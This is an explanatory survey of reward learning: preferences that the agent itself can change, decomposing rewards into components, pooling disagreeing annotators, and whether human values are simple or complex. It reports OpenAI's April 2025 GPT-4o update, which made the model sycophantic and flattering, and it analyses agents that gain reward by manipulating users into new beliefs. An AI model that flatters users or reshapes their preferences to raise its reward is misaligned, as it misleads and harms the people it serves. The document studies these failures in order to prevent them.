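Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order her some fast food. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use this example to ask which request the assistant should obey in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person has a separate reward function for each state of mind, and the agent's actions can change the person's state of mind. If some policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the agent should follow it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward function to use to score each step.

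Which of a person's preferences we count can change which action scores best. Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. If we score each step by Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total $-100 + 100 + 100 = +100$, while doing nothing totals 0. If we score all three steps by his original preferences, they total −300.

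Relying on the original preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. But once he is a poet he hates it, and rates every further step at −10. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Whose ratings count | Why this seems right | Objection |
|---|---|---|
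| The person's at each moment | They are the one living through it | Over three or more steps, it pays to convert Bob |
| The person's at the end | People's judgement improves with hindsight | It pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
| The person's at the start | The agent should gain nothing by changing them | Early views get locked in, and Derek ends up miserable |
| Those they would have had without the agent | People can still develop naturally | The agent can't help them develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
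| The person's at each moment, but the agent must leave their natural development unchanged | This rules out influence | Often the agent can do nothing at all |
| The person's right now, ignoring the future | The agent can't plan to change them | Some influence pays off immediately, and the agent is less capable |
| Those of one chosen state of mind, such as one free of bias | It gives a single standard | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
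| All of them: no possible self may be worse off than without the agent | It harms no one by their own standards | Often only inaction qualifies, as with Bob |

Today's systems roughly follow some of these answers. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots trained on comparisons are closer to the second, because people judge an answer after reading it, by which point flattery can already have swayed them.

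Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because users click before they lose trust in it. An agent that plans further ahead takes that loss of trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the agent time to benefit from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a change of mind is permanent: if a person can give higher average ratings after the change than before it, influencing them always yields higher total ratings over a long enough horizon.

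We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is good or bad. Bob's ratings could equally describe a child who hates piano practice at first and later loves it, and most people would be happier with a teacher influencing the child than with the influence on Bob. More data wouldn't settle this, because Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every reward function and how each one changes. In Ben's case, better evidence about his beliefs would show which can he wanted.

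Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. They also acknowledge that the reward functions in their model rate what happens but can't directly rate a change from one reward function to another. Alice's first request expressed a preference about such a change, since it concerned which of her later wishes the assistant should follow. Adding such preferences to the model would give her request some formal weight, though those preferences might change too.

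## Dividing a reward into components

Alice's wish to eat healthily and her craving for fast food can both affect a single order, and an assistant would serve her better if it knew how much each one counts. A component is a partial reward for one such concern. The whole reward is a weighted sum of components, like the earlier sums over features and written criteria.

The delivery robot owner's reward has two components, minutes and flowerbeds, both features that anyone could measure. For a chatbot, a component is more often a neural network's score for a quality such as honesty or humour.

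Researchers get components in three ways. They can name attributes in advance and have people, or a language model in their place, rate answers on each one. They can look for the directions in which judgements differ between people. Or they can look for properties that vary between answers, then find out which ones affect people's choices.

### Naming the attributes first

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, build a reward model from ten attributes, including helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and readability. It works in four steps:

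1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. A small network turns the embedding into ten scores, one per attribute, and estimates how uncertain each score is.
3. Another network reads only the prompt and produces ten weights.
4. The weighted sum of the scores is the reward, which predicts choices through the Bradley–Terry model.

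Each label in the training data records either which answer is better overall or which is better on a particular attribute. Because the weights depend on the prompt, the same scores can lead to different choices. Suppose one answer scores 2 for correctness and 0 for readability, and another scores 0 and 3. The first answer wins by 4 to 3 on a medical question with weights of 2 for correctness and 1 for readability. The second wins by 3 to 1 on a birthday poem with weights of 0.5 and 1.

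Asking ten extra questions about every pair takes a lot of labeling, so the method selects the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. It learned the attributes faster with these questions than with randomly chosen ones, and predicted overall preferences about as well. But the attribute labels came from GPT-4o, so "honesty" in this model refers to what GPT-4o labeled as honest.

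The attributes can also be moral values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of value names and learn a grounding function, which measures how well behaviour fits each value, and a value system, which is one person's set of weights on the values. Two drivers can therefore agree about which roads are safe and still disagree about how much safety matters. In one of the paper's two simulated test cases, route choice on a road network modelled on Shanghai's, the researchers note that correlations between the values make the weights hard to learn.

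The delivery robot has the same difficulty if its owner only ever chooses between routes A and B, because trampling the flowerbed then always saves exactly three minutes. At temperature 1, her choices show that the penalty for trampling a flowerbed is 2 more than the penalty for three minutes. Penalties of 1 per minute and 5 per flowerbed fit this, but so do 2 and 8, or 0 and 2. Naming the components doesn't help here, because travel time and trampling never vary independently.

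### Learning how people differ

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, don't name anything in advance. Imagine a table $P$ with a row for each of $N$ people and a column for each of $M$ answers, where each entry is that person's reward for that answer. LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, assumes that this table is the product of two much smaller ones:

$$\underbrace{P}_{N \times M} = \underbrace{W}_{N \times B}\; \underbrace{R}_{B \times M}$$

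The $B$ rows of $R$ are components that everyone shares, and each row of $W$ holds one person's weights on them. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Nobody can list every possible answer, so in practice a trained layer on top of a language model's embeddings computes the components.

Training fits the components and everyone's weights together, to make each person's comparisons as likely as possible under Bradley–Terry. When someone new arrives, the algorithm keeps the components fixed and learns only that person's $B$ weights, which takes few comparisons. Suppose three neighbours all have a penalty of 1 per minute, but their penalties per flowerbed are 3, 5 and 7. Two components are enough:

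$$r_1 = -\text{minutes} - 3 \times \text{flowerbeds}, \qquad r_2 = -\text{minutes} - 7 \times \text{flowerbeds}$$

The neighbour with a penalty of 5 has half the weight on each. The robot needs to learn only one more number for a fourth neighbour.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. They trained it on 643 people and evaluated it on another 643, with fewer than four examples each on average. It correctly predicted 71 percent of the new people's choices, compared with 61 percent for a single reward shared by everyone. Both models used the same embeddings, so the shared model probably treated some real differences between people as noise. On summaries of Reddit posts, where the new people gave 50 examples each, the advantage was much smaller, 66.7 percent against 64.3 percent.

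A concern that everyone shares equally doesn't get its own component. If all the neighbours also have a penalty of 10 for waking a sleeping dog, that penalty becomes part of both $r_1$ and $r_2$. The method still needs only two components, although the neighbours now care about three things.

### Finding components in the answers

Principal component analysis is a simple way to find components without knowing who made each choice. This standard technique finds the direction in which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, applied it to 550,000 comparisons. For each pair of answers, they subtracted the rejected answer's embedding from the chosen one's to get a difference $z$. They used the directions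 that the analysis found in these differences as components.

With a small model, Gemma-2B, the best of the top 100 directions picked the preferred answer in 96 percent of test pairs about humour, compared with 69 percent for an ordinary reward trained on the same data. Luo and colleagues chose the best direction using the test pairs themselves, which inflates its score. But if all 100 directions had picked answers at random on the 80 or so pairs, the best would have scored only about 64 percent, so luck can't explain the 96 percent.

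These components contain less information about preferences than their name suggests. The method computes its directions from the products $zz^\top$, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes $z$ to $-z$ but doesn't change $zz^\top$. Apart from a step that centres the data, the directions therefore depend on how the answers differ, not on which ones people chose. Their signs are also arbitrary, so a direction might score humour or seriousness. The method still needs some of a person's choices to set the weights for that person.

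Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, keep these two questions apart on purpose. Their method also has three steps:

1. For each pair of answers, subtract one embedding from the other. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference using a few entries from a list of learned features. The list has 32 features, and about four are active for any one pair.
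2. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and ask it for a short description, such as "uses emojis". Have a language model label other pairs using only this description, and keep the feature if the labels match its activity significantly better than chance.
3. Use people's choices to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

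The first two steps find a dataset's *measurable* preferences, the properties on which its paired answers differ. The third step finds its *expressed* preferences, the properties that predict which answer people chose. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the dataset can't show whether people value politeness, however many comparisons it contains.

Two datasets show how much this depends on the way researchers generate the answers. Contributors to PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. For Community Alignment, researchers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed much more in content, such as whether they discussed social justice.

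Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They used AUC to measure how well a model predicted which answer won. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random pair in which the first answer won than to a random pair in which the first answer lost. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a full reward model averaged 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

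A language model also compared the features with the reasons people had written for their choices, which the method had not used. It judged that at least one active feature matched the person's reason in 60.4 percent of 5,000 pairs. Four inactive features chosen at random matched 33.3 percent of the time, so the active features are informative, but a match is fairly easy to get by chance.

Readable features can be much less accurate than an ordinary reward model on other datasets. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on another dataset, where it predicted 60.4 percent of choices, compared with 83.5 percent for an ordinary reward model. That dataset included mathematics problems, which Movva and colleagues had deliberately left out. A related method, from *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026),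 builds such features into the reward model itself and reached 75.7 percent in the same test.

Some of the expressed preferences conflict:

| Dataset | Property of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, judged for helpfulness and harmlessness | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
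| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets to train a single model, which then receives contradictory signals.

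When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the figure for sustainability, they found that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the questions. About three quarters of the annotators also described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so the figure doesn't show that people dislike sustainability. But a reward model could still learn to penalise it everywhere, even where it is relevant.

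In Chatbot Arena, the refusal feature picked out pairs in which one answer rightly refused a toxic request and users chose the other, which often complied. Movva and colleagues judged these choices to be wrong, so they reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest feature values and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent, and its other abilities didn't measurably suffer.

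### The same reward with different components

Let $S$ be the number of minutes plus the number of flowerbeds on one of the delivery robot's trips, and $D$ the minutes minus the flowerbeds. The owner's total penalty is then

$$\text{minutes} + 5 \times \text{flowerbeds} = 3S - 2D$$

Penalties of 3 on the sum and −2 on the difference therefore fit equally well. Route A has 2 minutes and 1 flowerbed, so $S$ is 3, $D$ is 1 and the total penalty is $9 - 2 = 7$, as before. The totals agree on every possible trip, so none of the owner's choices could be evidence for one description over the other. Someone who took the second description literally would conclude that she enjoys having more minutes than flowerbeds.

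The same thing happens with many people. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$WR = (WA)(A^{-1}R)$$

so mixing the components and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate leaves every reward unchanged. LoRe's rule that the weights are positive and add up to 1 excludes some of these alternatives but not all. The three neighbours with flowerbed penalties of 3, 5 and 7 could also be mixtures of components with penalties of 1 and 9. Their weights on the second component would then be 25, 50 and 75 percent, and the components would describe people more extreme than anyone on the street.

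Observing more people helps determine how many components are needed to explain their choices. The owner's choices alone can be explained with one component, her total reward. When the data include neighbours who give flowerbeds a different weight, one component is no longer enough, but we still can't tell from everyone's choices which two to use.

Labels can settle what the components are. If people also say which trip was quicker and which did less damage to flowerbeds, the components are time and flowerbed damage by definition, and people's choices between trips determine the weights as long as time and damage vary separately. Somebody still has to think of the right components to label.

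Sparsity favours components that describe each difference between options with as few numbers as possible. If most pairs of trips on one street differ in minutes or in flowerbeds but not in both, describing such a difference takes one number when the components are minutes and flowerbeds, but two when they are $S$ and $D$. On another street, avoiding a flowerbed always takes one extra minute, so $S$ never changes and $D$ alone describes every difference. A sparse method would choose $D$ there, although the owner's values are the same on both streets.

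Wang and colleagues showed how much the training method matters in a real reward model. Their model has several "experts" that score answers and a router that weights each expert according to the prompt. They trained the same network on the same Reddit questions in two ways. One used only people's choices. The other also rewarded the network for relying on few experts per prompt, using all the experts about equally often overall, and keeping the experts' scores uncorrelated.

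| | Choices only | With sparsity and diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| Correlation between experts' scores | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Share of an expert's top prompts that belong to its main topic | 60.8% | 84.8% |

The two versions had very different components but predicted choices almost equally well. The one that is harder to interpret was slightly more accurate.

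The sparse experts were also easier to recombine. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues adjusted only the router, using 50 examples of a new preference, such as one for creative language. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 percent with the sparse experts, and by 9.6 points with the ordinary ones. One set of components can therefore be more useful than another without being a truer description of people's preferences.

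What the experts represent is less clear. The router reads only the prompt, so an expert that it uses for cooking questions corresponds to a topic, not to anything people value in an answer. In a follow-up, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, describe each expert by the pairs of answers where it matters most. They measure this by

$$c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big|r_k(x, y_w) - r_k(x, y_l)\big|$$

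where $\pi_k(x)$ is the router's weight on expert $k$, and $r_k$ is that expert's score for the chosen answer $y_w$ or the rejected answer $y_l$. They also trained the model to keep these contributions sparse. On Reddit data, the expert agreed with the whole model on 93 percent of the examples this method selected to describe it, compared with 62 percent for the earlier method. The follow-up acknowledges that nobody knows the true structure of the preferences, so its tests can't show that any description of an expert is the only correct one.

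### One reward for people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when developers pool comparisons from people who disagree and fit a single reward, that reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another answer.

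The proof is short in the form that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give. Assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Setting the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero then gives, for every answer $y$,

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_z\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)}_{\text{predicted}} \;=\; \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_z\, P(y \succ z)}_{\text{Borda count}}$$

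where the average is over the answers $z$ that appear in the comparisons. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

Suppose a street shares the delivery robot, everyone has a penalty of 1 per minute, and nobody makes mistakes. Sixty percent of the residents have a penalty of 1 per flowerbed, so they prefer A to C and C to B. The other 40 percent have a penalty of 5 per flowerbed, so they prefer C to B and B to A.

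| Route | Share who prefer it to A | To B | To C | Borda count | Borda count if nobody compares B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 0% | 20% | – |
| C | 40% | 100% | – | 70% | 40% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other routes, but the learned reward ranks C highest because everyone prefers C to B. It predicts that residents will choose C over A 58 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of them do. If the comparisons had left out B, which the robot was never going to take, A would have come first. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-copies of a chatbot's answer can also change the learned rewards.

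The residents can also manipulate the result. If the majority pretended to prefer B to C, A would have the highest Borda count.

C, the route the rule picks, also has the best average return, at −4 compared with −4.6 for A, but the comparisons don't establish this. If the minority's flowerbed penalty were 3.2 instead of 5, everyone would make exactly the same comparisons, but A's average return would rise to −3.88, making it the best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these.

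This matters most when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users, who mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20 percent who need it and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is then 1.2, but 80 percent of users vote against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

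Asking each person more than one question can reveal some of the differences between people that are lost when their answers are pooled. Halpern and colleagues explain that with a single comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. If we asked everyone the same question twice, indifferent people would change their answer half the time, while people with strong views would rarely change theirs. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

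Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of fixed features can make pooling worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that, for some populations and features, the fitted reward ranks one answer above another that everyone prefers. This can happen because the same few weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong.

Pooling can also hide a conflict between components. In HH-RLHF, people made some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the usual training ignores this difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness and 25 percent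 for the model trained on both.

Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so an answer that is very helpful but also harmful gets a wide range. Judging answers by the bottom of their range reduced the figure to 13 percent for one version of the method, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method works even if nobody recorded which question each annotator was answering.

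### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The weights on components matter as much as the components themselves. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

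OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on many reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update that made the model more sycophantic had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

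Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A made-up example shows how such changes can still favor flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while each of two new signals gives the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 3. If either new signal is added alone with a weight of 0.2, the frank answer still scores higher, 2 to 1.6. If both are added at that weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.2 to 2.

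The checks before release had a similar weakness. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision. Because users' approval was part of both the training and the test, a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on the test.

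OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one signal at a time, so we don't know how much the thumbs signal contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users. Better weights might have prevented the flattery, but they wouldn't have solved that problem.

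### Do few features mean few values?

Since four active features per pair predict much of what people choose, it is tempting to conclude that people have only a few values. The argument needs four premises:

1. A few features predict most choices.
2. The choices they fail to predict are mostly noise.
3. The data gave each of a person's values a chance to affect some choice.
4. Each value shows up as a separate feature.

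The first premise is only roughly true. An AUC of 0.672 is closer to guessing than to perfect prediction, and the features miss about a third of what a full reward model can predict. The figure of four also applies to a single pair, while each dataset has its own list of 32 features. Most of the preferences Movva and colleagues found were specific to one dataset. They chose 32 partly because longer lists added redundant features and hardly improved prediction, which is some evidence that a short list is enough for any one dataset.

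LoRe's results count against the second premise. On PRISM, letting people have different weights raised accuracy by ten points for new users, which means much of what had looked like noise was disagreement. Movva and colleagues found a small example of such disagreement in Community Alignment, where most people prefer lists to paragraphs but an estimated 18 percent prefer paragraphs.

The third premise is false whenever the answers in a dataset are all alike in some important way. If no chatbot in the sample reveals something told in confidence, the comparisons contain no evidence about how much people value privacy. Values that almost everyone shares are especially likely to be missing from the data, because developers have usually already trained the chatbots to respect them.

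The fourth premise fails even in the simplest case. When the owner chooses only between A and B, a single feature, whether the route takes the shortcut, predicts her choices as well as anything could, even though she cares about both time and flowers. One value can also produce several features. Someone who wants clear answers may favour headings, short sentences and concrete examples. Some features, like the one for sustainability, may reflect the questions in the dataset more than anything people value.

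LoRe describes hundreds of people with only a few shared components, but this does not support the argument, because the number of components reflects only how people's rewards differ. The neighbours' shared concern for the dog added nothing to that number. A short list of features could still help predict values a person has never expressed, as long as people's values tend to go together, even if each person has many.

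## Predicting unstated values from a few known ones

People care about far more outcomes than they ever act on, compare or talk about. Most people have never found a scorpion in their bedroom, for example, so nothing they have done shows how they would feel about one. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample the value generalisation problem.

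Let $V(o)$ be how much a person would value an outcome $o$ if they encountered it. A learner could resolve every ambiguity in the evidence, and so estimate $V(o)$ correctly for every outcome the person has acted on or judged, but still be wrong about all other outcomes. This differs from the ambiguity about Ben's can of anchovies, where the learner saw a choice and couldn't tell what it meant.

Predicting what people value gets harder as a machine can affect more things. A program that picks the next song only has to predict reactions to songs, while a machine that could develop new technologies would have to predict reactions to things that have never existed. Spotify can often predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band from what similar listeners like. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this approach works for everything people care about, because many outcomes depend on personal circumstances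 that few others share, and some have never happened to anyone.

### Values as means to other values

De Font-Reaulx's alternative is to work out *why* people value things. The argument has three premises:

1. People value many things because they expect them to bring about or protect something more basic.
2. How much they value the means depends on what they believe about causes.
3. A learner can find out enough about the basic values and the beliefs.

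If these are true, the learner can compute the value of an outcome the person has never considered. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health and believes scorpions are dangerous.

To support the first premise, de Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who says he exercises to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. De Font-Reaulx also cites neuroscience studies that explain much of human motivation as a calculation of expected value.

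The formula separates an outcome's value for its own sake, $r(o)$, from the value it gets through its effects on other outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Impact is the expected value of what happens with respect to $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the same quantity if $o$ doesn't occur. Writing $\neg$ for "not", this simplifies to

$$\text{Impact}(o, x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big] \times \big[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

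The first bracket is what is at stake, and the second is the difference the person believes $o$ makes.

Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that vaccination would cut her risk from 30 to 10 percent, and she doesn't care about being vaccinated for its own sake. Then

$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = (-100 - 0) \times (0.10 - 0.30) = +20$$

De Font-Reaulx's formula for $V$ starts with −10, her expected loss from flu once she is vaccinated, and subtracts the −30 she would have expected anyway. The state value used in reinforcement learning would be the −10 alone. If she were already immune, the vaccine would make no difference, so $V$ would be 0.

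The probabilities have to describe causes. If careful people get vaccinated and also wash their hands more, vaccinated people will catch flu less often even if the vaccine does nothing. De Font-Reaulx therefore asks what would happen if someone *made* $o$ true, not what learning that $o$ is true would suggest. The sum should also include only direct effects. If flu matters to Miriam only because it always makes her miss work, counting both the flu and the missed work would double the vaccine's value to 40.

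### Working back from a known value

Now suppose the learner knows only that vaccination is worth +20 to Miriam. She may value flu at −100 and believe the vaccine cuts her risk by 20 percentage points. She may just as well value flu at −200 and believe the vaccine cuts her risk by 10 points, since $-200 \times -0.10$ is also +20. Or she may believe the vaccine does not protect her and get it out of solidarity, in which case $r(\text{vaccinated})$ is 20.

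These explanations lead the learner to different predictions about things she has never mentioned. An air filter that she thinks would cut her risk by 5 percentage points is worth 5 to her if flu is worth −100, and 10 if flu is worth −200. If she gets vaccinated only out of solidarity, the +20 is no evidence of how much she values an air filter.

Knowing more of her values helps. Let $b_i$ be what is at stake for her in a basic concern $x_i$, and $\Delta_i(o)$ the change in its probability that she expects from $o$. Then

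$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i b_i\, \Delta_i(o)$$

This has the same form as the weighted sums of features in earlier sections, with the expected changes as features and the stakes as weights. If Miriam has three basic concerns and the learner knows her beliefs, then three known values determine all three stakes, provided that she values those three outcomes only as means and that they affect her concerns in sufficiently different proportions. The learner can then calculate the value she places on any other outcome that matters to her only as a means.

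But if the person could value *any* outcome for its own sake, her known values wouldn't let the learner predict the value of a new outcome, because $r(o)$ could be any number, and so could $V(o)$. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, either that people value only a few things for their own sake or that the learner can tell which things these are. De Font-Reaulx doesn't say how many things people value for their own sake.

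De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected these links because they represent values with utility functions. A utility function can record that Miriam values both vaccination and being free of flu, but not that she values one because of the other. Inverse reinforcement learning can make a related mistake by attaching the reward to being vaccinated. This reward correctly predicts her choice today, but a robot given it would still try to get her vaccinated after she became immune. A learner whose model of the world includes flu could avoid this by attaching the reward to being free of flu, and de Font-Reaulx suggests building such models into the method.

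### The complexity of value

Others argue that human values can't be reduced to a few principles. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argued that an AI far more capable than people could be given good goals, though not by any simple design, and recommended that it learn from human values in detail. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, an online reference entry, derives the thesis from three claims:

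1. What people want consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates (intrinsic complexity).
2. Attempts to reduce these facts to an elegant principle fail (incompressibility).
3. A description of what people want that is slightly incomplete can lose most of the value (fragility).

If all three are true, there may be no short, hand-written goal that would lead a powerful AI to achieve even 20 percent of the possible value. The thesis makes an exception for an AI that learns its goals by studying people, so it supports learning the reward over writing it by hand.

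For the first claim, Yudkowsky cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and honour. The list could be shorter if people wanted freedom only because it makes them happy. Yudkowsky tests this by looking for a way to get happiness without freedom. A powerful enough agent that cared only about happiness would ignore freedom and fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. If we would object to that world, we don't want freedom only as a means to happiness.

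In de Font-Reaulx's terms, this thought experiment sets freedom's impact on happiness to zero to find what value is left. Suppose someone values freedom at 50, of which 30 comes from the happiness they expect from it. If they were certain to be just as happy without it, they would still value it at 20, and this would be $r(\text{freedom})$, assuming freedom had no other effects they cared about. The test's weakness is that people may not fully believe the guarantee of happiness while they imagine the case.

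The second claim rests partly on a counting argument. Fewer than one in $10^{24}$ of all possible 1,000-byte strings can be shortened by even 10 bytes, so Yudkowsky expects most clever reductions of human values to fail. But evolution, learning and culture produced human values, and these processes tend to leave regularities that most strings lack. The counting argument is a reason to distrust any particular proposal, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that no single demonstration shows they must all fail.

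Yudkowsky's example of fragility is an AI that understands everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to experience it. Such an AI could create a world with no value at all, but only if values combine in a particular way. If the total were a sum of twenty equal parts, none of them ever negative, ignoring one part would reduce the total by at most 5 percent of the maximum. If the parts multiply, a single zero makes the total zero. De Font-Reaulx's formula only adds, so it can represent this case only by treating "a good life that someone experiences" as a single outcome.

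Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, defend the thesis with a story about a Golem Genie that enforces any moral principles it is given, exactly as worded, throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one perfect experience. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want nothing but to lie on the ground. We would reject all three worlds, which suggests we value more than pleasure, the absence of suffering or satisfied desires.

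These examples are good evidence against a basic set with only one member, but much weaker evidence against a set of ten. Muehlhauser and Helm accept that they can't rule out every moral theory.

Their evidence from psychology shows that people often don't know why they want something, but not that they want many separate things. In one experiment, men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Few of the men noticed. Some praised the smile of the woman they had rejected, although the one they had chosen looked solemn. Such mistakes are also a difficulty for de Font-Reaulx, because asking people why they want something is the most obvious way to find out how their values are connected.

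Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest that even if people's current values are complex, the values they would hold after reflection might be simpler if they knew more and could choose their own desires. For example, they might no longer insist on regular ice cream.

### How much do the two views conflict?

De Font-Reaulx rejects the claim that human values are irreducibly complex, but this view overlaps a good deal with Yudkowsky's. A person could value 25 things for their own sake and thousands of others as means. Most of those thousands would then be predictable, as de Font-Reaulx argues, but leaving out one of the 25 could still be disastrous, as Yudkowsky argues.

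Program length makes the disagreement more precise. A program that contains $r$ and the person's causal beliefs $P$ needs only a few more lines to compute $V$, so

$$K(V) \le K(r) + K(P) + c$$

where $K$ is again the length of the shortest program and $c$ is the length of those extra lines. $V$ can be very complicated because the person has many beliefs, even if $r$ is short. An AI can learn about those beliefs as it learns other facts about the world. What remains in dispute is the length of $r$. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a separate entry with the same title as Yudkowsky's, agrees that the desire to survive explains innumerable actions, but denies that all of human life reduces to it.

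Almost everyone would dislike finding a scorpion in their bedroom, so a learner that knew only the average opinion would predict the cousin's reaction just as well as one that reasoned about health. Our own confidence in the prediction may also come partly from assumptions that people share about one another. A better test would be someone unusual, such as a zoologist who knows that this species is harmless. De Font-Reaulx's method would predict little concern, while a learner relying on the average opinion would predict alarm.

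A learner can predict that people would object to an unprecedented catastrophe. De Font-Reaulx points out that nobody has ever had to express an opinion on most such catastrophes, yet we know people would object because a catastrophe damages so many things they value. It is harder to predict objections to an outcome that looks good by every value on the learner's list. An example from LessWrong is a future that satisfies every human value except novelty, in which everyone might repeat one ideal experience forever. A learner that had missed novelty would rate this future very highly, and a powerful agent would pursue it for the same reason that the delivery robot drove through the greenhouse. Good predictions about ordinary outcomes are therefore weak evidence that the list is complete.

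### When a means becomes an end

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, defines values in a way that allows the list of them to grow. Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least some of its estimates of future reward as feelings attached to concepts. On this account, a human value is a mental representation that people have come to feel positively or negatively about because it covers situations in which they were rewarded before.

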